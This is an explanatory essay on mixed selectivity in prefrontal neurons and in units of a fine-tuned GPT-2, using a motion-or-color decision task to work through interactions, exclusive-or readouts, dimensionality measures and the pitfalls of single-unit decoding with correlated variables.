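# Mixed selectivity in fine-tuned language models: can a single hidden unit carry several task variables at once?

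## What is mixed selectivity, and what counts as a unit in a language model?

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its activity depends on more than one variable of a task. The term became common through recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. Researchers have since applied it to artificial neural networks, where the equivalent of a neuron is a unit, which is one number in the network's internal activity. A decision task that both fields use illustrates the idea.

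Each trial starts with a cue to judge either motion or color. Evidence of both kinds follows, each pointing left or right. The correct answer is the side the cued evidence points to, regardless of the other evidence. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques on this task with a display of moving colored dots, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024), Lin wrote the trials as text for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to reply "Choose left" or "Choose right".

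Four task variables define a trial: context (motion or color), motion sign, color sign and choice (each left or right). Color sign is the side that the color favors. In Lin's version, green always means left and red always means right. The evidence also varies in strength, which makes a trial easy or hard, but the correct answer depends on the sign, not the strength.

A condition is one combination of values of the task variables. Context, motion sign and color sign have two values each, which makes eight conditions. Choice adds none on correct trials because the other three variables determine it. Motion and color indicate the same choice in four conditions, so the context cue affects the correct choice only in the four where they conflict. A subject that ignored the cue and always followed motion would still be right in six of the eight conditions, so a subject can have fairly high overall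 accuracy without learning the rule.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Take two of the variables and give each the values 0 and 1. Let a be context (0 for color, 1 for motion) and b motion sign (0 for left, 1 for right). Four coefficients then describe the average activity r of any unit across the four combinations:

r = b0 + b1·a + b2·b + b3·a·b

The coefficient b0 is the activity when both variables are 0. A switch of context alone adds b1, and a switch of motion sign alone adds b2. The product a·b equals 1 only for rightward motion in the motion context, so b3 is whatever that combination adds beyond the two separate changes. This remainder is the interaction. Writing r(1,0) for the activity at a = 1 and b = 0, the four activities give it directly:

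b3 = r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

It is the effect of motion sign in the motion context minus the effect of motion sign in the color context.

A unit has pure selectivity when its activity depends on one variable only. Here is a made-up unit that follows motion sign and nothing else:

| | Motion left | Motion right |
|---|---|---|
| Color context | 2 | 6 |
| Motion context | 2 | 6 |

The interaction is 6 − 2 − 6 + 2 = 0, and b1 is 0 as well.

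Linear mixed selectivity means that the activity is a sum of separate effects of two or more variables. In the next unit the motion context adds 3 and rightward motion adds 4, each regardless of the other:

| | Motion left | Motion right |
|---|---|---|
| Color context | 2 | 6 |
| Motion context | 5 | 9 |

Again the interaction is zero: 9 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 0.

With nonlinear mixed selectivity the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, and no sum of separate effects reproduces the activities:

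| | Motion left | Motion right |
|---|---|---|
| Color context | 2 | 3 |
| Motion context | 5 | 10 |

Rightward motion raises this unit's activity by 1 when the rule is color and by 5 when the rule is motion. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, (10 − 5) − (3 − 2) = 4.

Interactions take many forms. In the best-known form, a cell responds to only one combination of features. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, treat this as a special case of a broader class. A less obvious form is a crossing unit, whose activities for left and right are 2 and 6 in the color context and 6 and 2 in the motion context. Its average activity is 4 for each direction and 4 for each context, so neither variable has an effect of its own, but the interaction is −8.

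The size of an interaction matters as much as its existence. In the nonlinear table, the four activities average 5, and their squared deviations from it add up to 38. Context accounts for 25 of this, motion sign for 9, and the interaction for 4, or about a tenth of the variation between conditions. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) applies the same decomposition to vectors inside networks of the type used for language models, with the task and the current token as the two variables.

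The three-way classification comes from neuroscience, and Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) define its terms in *Mixed selectivity*. Under their definition, mixed selectivity requires consistent activity that varies with several statistically independent variables. To classify a neuron, they propose predicting its firing rate with two regressions, the first using the chosen variables and the second adding products of those variables. If the products improve prediction on held-out data, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, followed much the same two steps with neurons from macaques that were free to look at each other. The two variables were what the monkey looked at and how socially engaged it was.

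A regression that leaves out the product of two task variables can mislead. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) give a standard equation of this kind in *The geometry of cognition*. With equal numbers of trials in every condition, it would return a coefficient of zero for both variables of the crossing unit, even though the unit depends strongly on them. The paper uses "mixed selectivity" in one passage for nonlinear combinations of variables and in another for any neuron that encodes several variables at once. Tye and colleagues also use the broader sense, which includes linear mixing.

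The requirement that variables be independent matters in the motion-or-color task because choice agrees with motion sign in six of the eight conditions. A unit that follows choice alone will therefore also correlate with motion sign, and a careless analysis will count it as mixed. *INTENSE* (2026), which presents a method for finding selective neurons in calcium-imaging data, attributed about 40% of apparent cases of mixed selectivity to correlations among the behavioral variables.

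The class of a unit depends on the variables that the researcher picks, and no statistical correction removes this problem. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It can validly be described as having linear mixed selectivity for the two forms or pure selectivity for praise in general. The motion-or-color task shows the problem more clearly. Suppose a unit's activity is 1 when the choice is right and 0 when it is left. The unit is pure if choice is one of the variables. If the variables are context and motion sign instead, then in trials where the color points left, its activity is 1 for rightward motion in the motion context and 0 in the other three conditions, which gives an interaction of 1. The interaction is also 1 when the color points right. Any unit that tracks the correct choice therefore has nonlinear mixed selectivity for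 the variables that determine the choice, because the rule of the task contains the interaction.

### What a transformer computes, and where its units are

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For each token it computes a vector, the hidden state, which every layer updates and passes on. The smallest GPT-2, which Lin used, has 12 layers and a hidden state of 768 coordinates.

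Each layer updates the hidden state twice. The attention heads, 12 per layer in this model, make the first update. Each head assigns a weight to every token so far, forms a weighted average of information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. A cue at the start of a prompt can therefore affect what the network computes many tokens later, when it processes the numbers for motion and color.

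Then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. In the smallest GPT-2, the block forms 3,072 weighted sums of the hidden state's coordinates and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Each resulting value is an MLP neuron. The block then adds weighted combinations of these values back to the hidden state. Larger models have more neurons, and *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024) counts 6,400 in each layer of GPT-2 XL.

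After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts the hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses this matrix to relate hidden states to the possible answers of a task. In the decision task, the final hidden state of a model that answers correctly must carry the choice just before the word "left" or "right", because the scores for both words are computed only from that state. The information could be concentrated in a few of the 768 coordinates or spread across many.

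Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower task. It changes the weights but normally not the architecture, so the model keeps the same units, with different inputs and effects.

The two kinds of unit differ in location and also in that an MLP neuron applies its own nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose that this sum takes the values −2, 1, 1 and 4 in the four conditions of a 2-by-2 table. The interaction in the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0. A rectifier, the simplest of the usual nonlinear functions, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the values become 0, 1, 1 and 4 and the interaction becomes 2. The rectifier has turned a linear mixture into a nonlinear one. GPT-2 uses a smoother curve, which can do the same. Tye and colleagues also model biological neurons as a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, and they regard mixing as almost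 unavoidable in artificial units whose inputs carry different signals.

A coordinate of the hidden state has no nonlinear function of its own. It is a running total of what the attention heads and feed-forward blocks have added so far, and any interaction it shows comes from them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for units that the architecture makes special, such as MLP neurons, typically by applying a nonlinear function to each one. They see no reason to expect single coordinates of the hidden state to differ from any other direction. Results about one kind of unit are therefore weak evidence about the other.

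Research papers use "unit" and "neuron" inconsistently. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses "units" for whole attention heads and whole MLPs in GPT-2. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses "neurons" for the 5,120 coordinates of a feed-forward block's output. These are the numbers that the block adds to the hidden state, not MLP neurons in the sense above. Lin found that a single unit of the fine-tuned GPT-2 can encode several task variables, where a unit is a coordinate of the last layer's hidden state.

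### Polysemantic units and superposition

Readers can easily confuse mixed selectivity with two terms from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. One of them, "polysemantic", describes a unit that responds to several apparently unrelated features of the input, such as legal citations and the names of fish. Lin calls this similar to mixed selectivity, as do He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) in a comparison of methods from neuroscience and interpretability.

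Mixed selectivity is similar to polysemanticity but not identical to it. Context and motion sign belong to one task, and an experimenter can set them independently and measure how their effects combine. A list of unrelated things that excite a unit doesn't provide such a design. It may not include any text in which two of the features occur together, and without one the interaction can't be computed. A unit can also have mixed selectivity for closely related variables, such as the cue and the evidence here, and "polysemantic" describes such a unit poorly.

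Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions can contain at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then includes interference from others, which stays small as long as few features are active at once.

Superposition can produce polysemantic units, but they can also arise without it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with two features in two dimensions. If each feature starts with its own coordinate, rotating the pair of directions by 45 degrees makes both coordinates respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so they do not overlap. Both coordinates now have linear mixed selectivity, as defined above, even though the space has enough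 dimensions for both features. Likewise, 768 coordinates are more than enough for the four variables of the decision task. GPT-2 may well hold its many features of ordinary language in superposition, but mixed selectivity for context and motion sign would not be evidence of it.

### Two questions about one unit

Saying that a single unit carries several task variables can mean that an observer can read several variables from the unit's activity. Researchers usually test this with a decoder, a classifier trained to predict a task variable from activity, which interpretability researchers call a probe. It can also mean that the variables interact, so that the effect of one variable on the unit's activity depends on the value of another.

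The made-up units show how much the answers can differ. If the decoder is a single cutoff on the unit's activity, the best cutoff for the linear mixed unit identifies motion sign in all four conditions and context in three. For the nonlinear mixed unit, it identifies context in all four and motion sign in three. Both variables can be decoded from either unit at better than chance, but one can't tell from the scores that only the nonlinear one has an interaction. For the crossing unit, no cutoff beats chance for either variable, even though the unit's activity depends only on those two.

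## Why do neurons in the prefrontal cortex mix task variables?

The prefrontal cortex helps an animal follow rules and keep information in mind. Many of its neurons respond to mixtures of stimulus, rule and response, which made them hard to interpret for researchers looking for cells with a single function. One theory is that rule-based tasks require these mixtures. In *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics* (2010), Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues modeled a network that remembers the current rule as a stable pattern of activity. They found that when the correct response to a stimulus depends on the rule, neurons in the network must respond to combinations of stimulus and rule.

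In the model, neurons can mix task variables without special design, as long as they receive connections of random strength from the rest of the network and from sensory neurons. Rigotti and colleagues needed on average only three times as many of these randomly connected neurons as a purpose-built network would. The number grew in proportion to the number of events and rules, as long as each neuron responded to a large share of the events. Random wiring is probably not the whole explanation. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that it only partly accounts for the mixing in prefrontal recordings, and that a model whose connections also changed through learning matched the recordings more closely.

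### Exclusive-or in the motion-or-color task

The need for mixing is clearest in the four conditions where motion and color point to opposite sides. If the motion goes right, the correct choice is right in the motion context and left in the color context. Across all four conditions, the correct choice is left when either the context is motion or the motion goes right, but not both. Otherwise, the correct choice is right. This relation is called exclusive-or.

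Some later neuron has to extract the choice from the activity of others. A simple model of that neuron is a linear readout, which multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a cutoff. Pure and linear mixed units have no interaction, so r(1,1) + r(0,0) equals r(1,0) + r(0,1), with context as the first number and motion sign as the second. Any weighted sum s of these units has the same property:

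s(1,1) + s(0,0) = s(1,0) + s(0,1)

The two conditions before the equals sign require the choice "right" and the two after it the choice "left". To tell the pairs apart, the readout needs both sums of one pair above the cutoff and both sums of the other pair below it. The totals of the two pairs would then differ, but the equation requires them to be equal. No set of weights works, and adding more units of the same kind does not help because the equation still holds.

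One unit with an interaction is enough. Take a pure context unit, a pure motion unit, and the made-up nonlinear mixed unit with activities of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and give them weights of 5, 3 and −1:

| Condition | Context unit | Motion unit | Nonlinear unit | Weighted sum | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color context, motion left | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | right |
| Color context, motion right | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | left |
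| Motion context, motion left | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | left |
| Motion context, motion right | 1 | 1 | 10 | −2 | right |

A cutoff of −1 now separates the two choices. On a plot of the two pure units' activities, the four conditions form the corners of a square. Conditions with the same choice are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the two choices. The nonlinear unit adds a third axis and moves one corner out of the plane of the other three, so a flat surface can separate the two choices.

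The same argument applies to GPT-2. The difference between its scores for "left" and "right" is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final hidden state. If the model answers correctly in all four conditions, some of these coordinates must have an interaction between context and motion sign. The argument does not determine how many do, or how large the interaction is in each.

The conclusion is less strict in the brain because a neuron may combine its inputs nonlinearly in its dendrites, the branches that receive them, rather than just add them up. A person can also avoid the problem by working in steps. *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* mentions the argument that people who can put an exclusive-or rule into words may split it into two simpler tasks and solve one after the other. Good performance therefore doesn't prove that a given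 brain area mixes the variables, and only recordings can show whether it does.

### Decoding from 237 neurons

In 2013 a team that included three of the four researchers behind the 2010 model tested the theory on recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw two different objects in turn and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, they took one of two tests. In the recognition test, they saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall test, they saw three objects and had to look at the two they had seen earlier, in the same order. The first object came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three, so with two tests there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The tests alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials.

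The recordings covered 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the analysis used the part of each trial before the test. A large proportion of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mainly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and after one particular first object.

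A linear decoder that used all 237 neurons identified the test type, the first object and the second object with peak accuracies close to 100%. The researchers then removed what they called classical selectivity, a neuron's average preference for one value of a variable. For the test type, they added noise to each neuron's activity until its average was the same in recognition and recall, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. The decoder could still identify the test type, with accuracy that was at chance early in the trial and rose toward the original level as the monkeys saw the objects. The same was true of the two objects, and accuracy increased with the number of neurons.

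The crossing unit and a pure motion unit show how this can happen. The crossing unit's activity is 2 for left motion and 6 for right motion in the color context, and the reverse in the motion context. The pure motion unit's activity is 2 for left and 6 for right in both contexts. Neither unit alone distinguishes the contexts, but their summed activity is 4 for left and 12 for right in the color context, and 8 for both directions in the motion context. A cutoff of 10 identifies the context correctly in three of the four conditions.

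It can't do so in all four conditions, because the combined activity still averages 8 in each context, so at least one condition must fall on the wrong side of any cutoff. One error lowers accuracy much less with 24 conditions than with four. This fits the rise in accuracy during the trial, when each new object increased the number of conditions.

The monkey data are limited because the researchers did not record all the neurons at the same time. Instead, they combined recordings from different trials of the same condition and treated them as simultaneous. This discards any fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial, although the researchers found no appreciable effect on decoding.

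### How to count dimensions

The exclusive-or example suggests measuring how much mixing a population contains by its dimensionality. The average activities of N neurons in one condition define a point in a space with N axes, and dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to specify the points for all conditions. Counting these axes directly gives too high a number in real recordings, because noise scatters the points in every direction.

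The 2013 team counted classifications instead. A two-way classification assigns every condition to one of two groups, A or B, and with c conditions there are 2^c ways to do this. For a given classification, the researchers trained a linear readout to give the same answer on all trials of a condition, then checked it on trials that they had held back. From such tests they estimated N_c, the number of classifications that a linear readout can perform. The dimensionality is then

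d = log2 N_c

which can't exceed the number of conditions.

The four conflict conditions of the motion-or-color task can be divided into two classes in 16 ways. With only pure units, a linear readout can perform 14 of these classifications, all except exclusive-or and its reverse. Adding the nonlinear unit lets it perform all 16. On a log2 scale, this is an increase from about 3.8 to 4. With so few conditions, the logarithm understates the change, since the points representing them now span three dimensions instead of a plane.

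With 24 conditions, about 16.8 million classifications are possible. During the delay after the second object, the recorded activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions once the researchers enlarged the population. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same level of noise stayed below 8 dimensions, which corresponds to fewer than 256 classifications. The recorded activity also reached the maximum in the delay after the first object, when there were only eight conditions.

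The team resampled the 237 neurons to enlarge the population. They created each new neuron by taking a recorded one and swapping the object labels, so that its response to object A became its response to object B. This assumes that the cortex contains other neurons that respond in the same ways to different objects. The researchers checked that the procedure did not create artificial dimensions, but the figure of 24 is still an extrapolation from the 237 recorded cells to a larger population.

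The population would also have 24 dimensions if each neuron responded to only one of the 24 conditions, so high dimensionality alone does not show that neurons mix variables in many different ways. The team ruled out this explanation because most neurons responded in many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the result.

### What happens when the monkey makes a mistake

If the extra dimensions help a monkey choose correctly, there should be fewer of them when it makes a mistake. The monkeys made enough errors to check this only in the recall test, which had 12 conditions, and only for 121 neurons. The dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well on error trials, so the information about the objects had not been lost.

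The researchers then split each neuron's activity into a linear part, which sums the separate effects of the task variables, and a nonlinear remainder. The difference in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when they removed the linear part but almost disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part. The drop in dimensionality on error trials therefore came from weaker or less consistent interactions between the variables. In control analyses, the number of trials, the average firing rate and the variability of single neurons did not explain the drop.

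This is a correlation, and something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have disturbed both the interactions and the behavior. The researchers suggested that variation in task-irrelevant inputs could be such a cause. A nonlinear mixed neuron's response to an object depends on its other inputs, so if the irrelevant ones vary from trial to trial, they change how the neuron combines the relevant ones. On this account, pure and linear mixed responses are less useful than nonlinear ones but more robust, which would explain why the objects remained easy to decode.

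*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar pattern in mice. The mice had to combine a sample cue and a test cue to know which way to turn for a reward, and the correct turn depended on the exclusive-or of the two. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, toward the back of the brain, carried 86% less information about this exclusive-or on error trials than on correct ones. Two other areas, including the primary visual cortex, showed smaller differences. The comparison used trials with identical cues, so what the mice saw can't explain these differences.

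### Other costs and benefits

Nonlinear mixing also makes it harder to apply learning to a new situation. Suppose a readout learns to distinguish left from right motion in the color context, and then has to do the same in the motion context without more training. It succeeds if it reads from a pure motion unit. If it reads from the crossing unit, it learns that high activity means right, and then gets every trial in the motion context wrong. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that, according to earlier work it summarizes, high-dimensional activity supports flexibility and memory capacity, while low-dimensional activity makes abstraction and generalization easier.

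The prefrontal cortex may use both kinds of representation at different moments. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Their prefrontal activity first represented the numbers together with details such as their order. It then represented the decision in a low-dimensional form that did not depend on the numbers, and a decoder trained on some number pairs also worked on others.

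*New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) reviews further benefits of mixing. A population with nonlinear mixing can transmit information with fewer decoding errors. It needs more neurons than a pure code but no more spikes, the electrical pulses that account for much of a neuron's energy use. Circuits also need less precise wiring if any sizable group of neurons carries the relevant information. Mixing can reduce errors and still be fragile in the way just described, because the two effects can involve different disturbances. Random noise in a neuron's output is less harmful if the patterns for different conditions are far apart, but an irrelevant input that enters the mixture changes the patterns themselves.

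### Studies that found little nonlinear mixing

Later recordings did not confirm the link between mixing and errors. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of Non-Linear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, analyzed neurons from monkeys that saw two stimuli in succession and reported whether the second matched the first in location, shape or both, depending on the task. They counted a neuron as nonlinear if a statistical test found an interaction between the second stimulus and whether it was a match. While the second stimulus was on the screen, 12.3% of neurons in trained monkeys met this criterion in the location task and 6.7% in the shape task.

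The theory suggests that more complex tasks should involve more nonlinear mixing. Dang and colleagues compared the shape task with the task that required both shape and location, using the same stimuli, and found nonlinear mixing in almost the same share of neurons (4.1% and 4.4%). They also found no evidence that nonlinear mixing predicted performance. Using a different method to estimate dimensionality, they found about 10 dimensions in the location task but fewer than 3 in the shape task, so trained monkeys may not need high-dimensional activity for every task of this kind.

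The test had a significance level of 5%, so about 5% of neurons with no interaction would pass it by chance. Shares of 4% or 6% are therefore hardly distinguishable from none, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that chance could account for most of the selective cells in their comparison of the two tasks. The test can also miss weak interactions, and neurons could qualify for the error analysis with only three match and three nonmatch trials at a location. Many small interactions could still add dimensions to a population even if few neurons passed the test individually.

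Whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed also depends on which variables the analysis uses. A neuron that fires more for every match is pure if match is one of the variables, but nonlinear mixed if the variables are the first and second stimulus. The same applies to the unit that tracked only the choice in the motion-or-color task. The analysis therefore classified some neurons as pure even though they had already combined the two stimuli in the way the task requires. The 2013 study used the remembered objects and the test type as its variables, so the two sets of results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

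In a later paper from the same laboratory, *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether a neuron's preference for a location changed when the stimulus came second instead of first. It did in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). Prefrontal neurons were more selective overall, but a difference remained after the researchers matched the samples for this (8.6% against 6.6%). Again there was no appreciable difference between correct and error trials, but nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex increased within a session as the monkeys' performance improved.

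Together, the studies support the view that nonlinear mixing is useful for some computations, but the evidence that a monkey fails without it is mixed.

### Generalists and specialists

The most extensive evidence on how task variables are distributed across neurons comes from mice. Posani and colleagues analyzed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions, recorded while the animals turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. For a block of trials at a time, the image was more likely to appear on one side. For each neuron, a statistical model estimated the effects of eight variables, including the image's side and contrast, the block, the mouse's choice, the reward and whisker movements.

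If neurons were specialists, those in one region should fall into groups with similar profiles, some responding mainly to the image and others mainly to the choice. The team searched for such groups. Because a clustering algorithm always returns some clusters, they compared the results with those from artificial data that had the same averages and correlations but no real clusters. Only the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary area for touch showed more clustering than the artificial data. Clustering weakened from sensory toward cognitive regions. It appeared again when the team pooled neurons from the whole cortex, so there is specialization between regions even where there is little within them.

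A neuron without a category need not have nonlinear mixed selectivity. The model described each neuron as a sum of separate effects, and random linear mixtures would also leave a region without clusters. For evidence of interactions, one has to look at the dimensionality of the population. Posani and colleagues did this for 16 conditions, with two measures that gave different pictures. One measure counts the share of classifications that a linear readout can perform, much as in the 2013 study. It was above 90% of the maximum in every region. The other, the participation ratio, was higher in cognitive regions than in sensory ones. If λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the activity, it equals

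(λ1 + λ2 + …)² / (λ1² + λ2² + …)

The two measures can differ because the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with small variance. Suppose that context, motion sign and their interaction occupy three perpendicular directions, with variances of 25, 9 and 4. The participation ratio is 38² / (625 + 81 + 16) = 2, even though the activity spans three dimensions. Without noise, a linear readout could still use the interaction direction to solve exclusive-or. According to an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, dimensionality has no single definition, so the same activity can be both high- and low-dimensional.

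Researchers do find specialized neurons. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* lists cells in the visual cortex that respond to movement in one direction, and rat prefrontal neurons with specialized responses to confidence and reward. In the monkeys that compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, only to order or only to the decision, while others had mixed responses. Vaccari and colleagues discuss a paralyzed patient in whose parietal cortex different groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, neurons randomly mixed the side of the body with whether the patient imagined or attempted the movement.

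How common specialized neurons seem to be depends partly on how researchers look for them. Liam Paninski, a senior author of the mouse study, told The Transmitter that researchers recording with a single electrode can overlook quieter neurons nearby that respond to a range of stimuli. Vaccari and colleagues add that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed ones that nobody has tested with enough variables. For example, a neuron recorded only in the color context could not show any effect of context. Pure selectivity is therefore harder to establish than mixed selectivity, because testing another variable could always reveal that the neuron responds to it too.

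The mouse study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* reports that most neurons encode several variables, but that any one variable is difficult to decode from an individual neuron and becomes readable only in a population. Lin's claim about GPT-2 concerns single coordinates of the hidden state, so it relies on the kind of decoding that is difficult in the mouse.

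## What does decoding several variables from one unit show?

To decode a task variable from one unit, a researcher records the unit's activity on many trials and trains a decoder on that single number. Lin used logistic regression, a simple classifier, separately for context, motion sign, color sign and choice. For an activity x, logistic regression computes the probability that the answer is, say, "right" as

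p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts the weight w and the offset b to make p high on trials where the answer is "right" and low on the others. The decoder predicts "right" when p is above one half.

A decoder can do well on its own training trials by fitting their noise. Lin therefore used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the trials into five parts and tests the decoder on each part after training it on the other four. For a baseline, Lin repeated the analysis with the variable's values shuffled across trials. Shuffling breaks any link between the unit's activity and the variable, so accuracy should drop to about 50% for a variable with two equally common values.

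The probability p is above one half exactly when w·x + b is positive. With a single number as input, the decoder is therefore a cutoff at x = −b/w.

Logistic regression does not always find the cutoff with the fewest errors. The made-up linear mixed unit had activities of 2 and 6 in the color context and 5 and 9 in the motion context. A cutoff between 2 and 5 identifies the context in three of the four conditions. Logistic regression instead puts the cutoff at 5.5, because the two contexts mirror each other around that value. It therefore misclassifies 5 and 6, and its accuracy without noise is 50%, even though the motion context always adds 3 to the unit's activity. The accuracies below are for the best cutoff, so they are the highest a single-cutoff decoder can achieve.

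### The ceiling on two accuracies

Two decoders that read the same unit place their cutoffs on the same number line. A cutoff for context and a cutoff for motion sign divide the line into at most three intervals, and within an interval neither prediction changes. The decoders can therefore produce at most three of the four combinations of context and motion sign. Whenever the missing combination occurs, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. If all four combinations are equally common, this happens on a quarter of the trials, so

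accuracy for context + accuracy for motion sign ≤ 200% − 25% = 175%

The linear mixed unit reaches this limit, with 100% for motion sign and 75% for context. No unit can give 90% for both.

With color sign as a third variable, three cutoffs divide the unit's activation into four intervals, too few to separate the eight combinations of the variables. At least one of the three predictions is therefore wrong on half of the trials, so the three accuracies can sum to at most 250%, an average of 83%.

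The limit is higher for correlated variables. Motion sign and choice disagree in only two of the eight conditions, one with rightward motion and a left choice and the other with the reverse. The decoders need to misclassify only one of these combinations, so their accuracies can add up to 187.5%.

None of this applies to a decoder that reads many units, because each variable can then have its own direction in activity space, and the decoder can reach 100% accuracy on all of them. Lin's figure captions refer to single units, but the appendix describes a regression on the whole vector of 768 coordinates. What a high accuracy means depends on whether the decoder received one unit or the whole vector.

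### A unit that carries only the choice

A unit can pass the decoding test for variables that it does not carry separately. To see this, let c be 1 in the motion context and −1 in the color context, and let m and k be the motion and color signs, each 1 for right and −1 for left. The correct choice is then

choice = ½m + ½k + ½cm − ½ck

In the motion context the two terms with k cancel, leaving m. In the color context the terms with m cancel, leaving k.

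If a unit's activity equals the choice, it matches motion sign in six of the eight conditions, so a cutoff at 0 decodes motion sign with 75% accuracy. The same is true of color sign. Accuracy for context is 50%, because both choices are equally common in both contexts. A researcher who did not analyze choice would conclude that the unit carries two independent variables. Comparison with a shuffled baseline would not reveal the mistake, because shuffling also breaks the link between motion sign and choice, which lowers the baseline to 50%, clearly below the unit's 75%.

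As shown earlier, such a unit is pure if the variables include choice and nonlinear mixed if they don't. By the equation, when the variables are context, motion sign and color sign, the unit has two separate effects and two interactions, each accounting for a quarter of its variance.

The remedy is to train and test the motion decoder on color-context trials only. In these trials the correct choice follows color, and motion sign varies independently of it. The accuracy for the choice unit falls to 50%, while a unit that carries motion sign itself stays above chance. The table compares four units without noise:

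| What the unit carries | Context | Motion sign | Color sign | Motion sign, color context only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Motion sign | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Context plus motion sign (activities 2, 6, 5 and 9) | 75% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Context times motion sign | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

This remedy can miss a unit that carries motion sign only when motion matters, because its decoding accuracy would also fall to 50% in the color context. In the motion context, motion sign and correct choice are identical, so only trials with wrong answers can separate them.

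Lin's prompts give the numbers for motion before those for color, which allows another check. Just after the motion numbers, no unit can carry color sign, so a color accuracy clearly above 50% would mean there is a mistake in the analysis. Choice could still be decoded with 75% accuracy there, from motion sign alone.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with correlated variables. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded from 139 mice in the wheel-turning task described earlier. They decoded each variable separately from groups of neurons and caution that some regions that seem to represent the side of the image may instead represent the choice. For single neurons, they compared only trials that differed in just one variable. Applying this rule to the motion-or-color task leads to the same remedy, because on correct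 trials with the same context, color sign and choice, motion sign can vary only in the color context.

With this stricter test, Meshulam and colleagues found that 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the image, and that fewer brain regions qualified than when they used decoding. Correlated variables are one possible reason for the difference. Another is that the test examines one noisy neuron at a time, so it can miss a weak signal that a decoder detects by pooling neurons.

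Correcting for correlations does not remove every false case. After the correction in *INTENSE*, 11.2% of the selective neurons in the mouse hippocampus still responded to two or more variables. Simulated neurons that truly responded to only one variable were still counted as responding to two or more in 4.5% of cases, so the method's errors probably explain some but not all of the remaining mixing.

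### A unit that the decoder misses

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. This unit, a version of the crossing unit described earlier, has activity c·m, the product of context and motion sign. No cutoff decodes either variable better than chance, so someone relying on the two accuracies would discard the unit.

Decoding within one context also solves this problem. High activity always means left in the color context and right in the motion context, so accuracy is 100% in each.

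A decoder can also miss a unit because the labels leave out what the unit carries. Lin's labels for motion and color record only which side the evidence favors. If a unit responds to strong motion in either direction, a decoder would identify motion sign from it with 50% accuracy, even though the unit carries information about how hard the trial is. In the hippocampal recordings, *INTENSE* found that linear correlation detected only 54% of the relationships found by a measure that can detect curved ones, and only 30% of those involving head or body direction.

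### Testing for an interaction

Rather than infer mixing from a set of accuracies, a researcher can estimate the interactions directly. With three variables, the equation for a unit's average activity becomes

r = b0 + b1·c + b2·m + b3·k + b4·cm + b5·ck + b6·mk + b7·cmk

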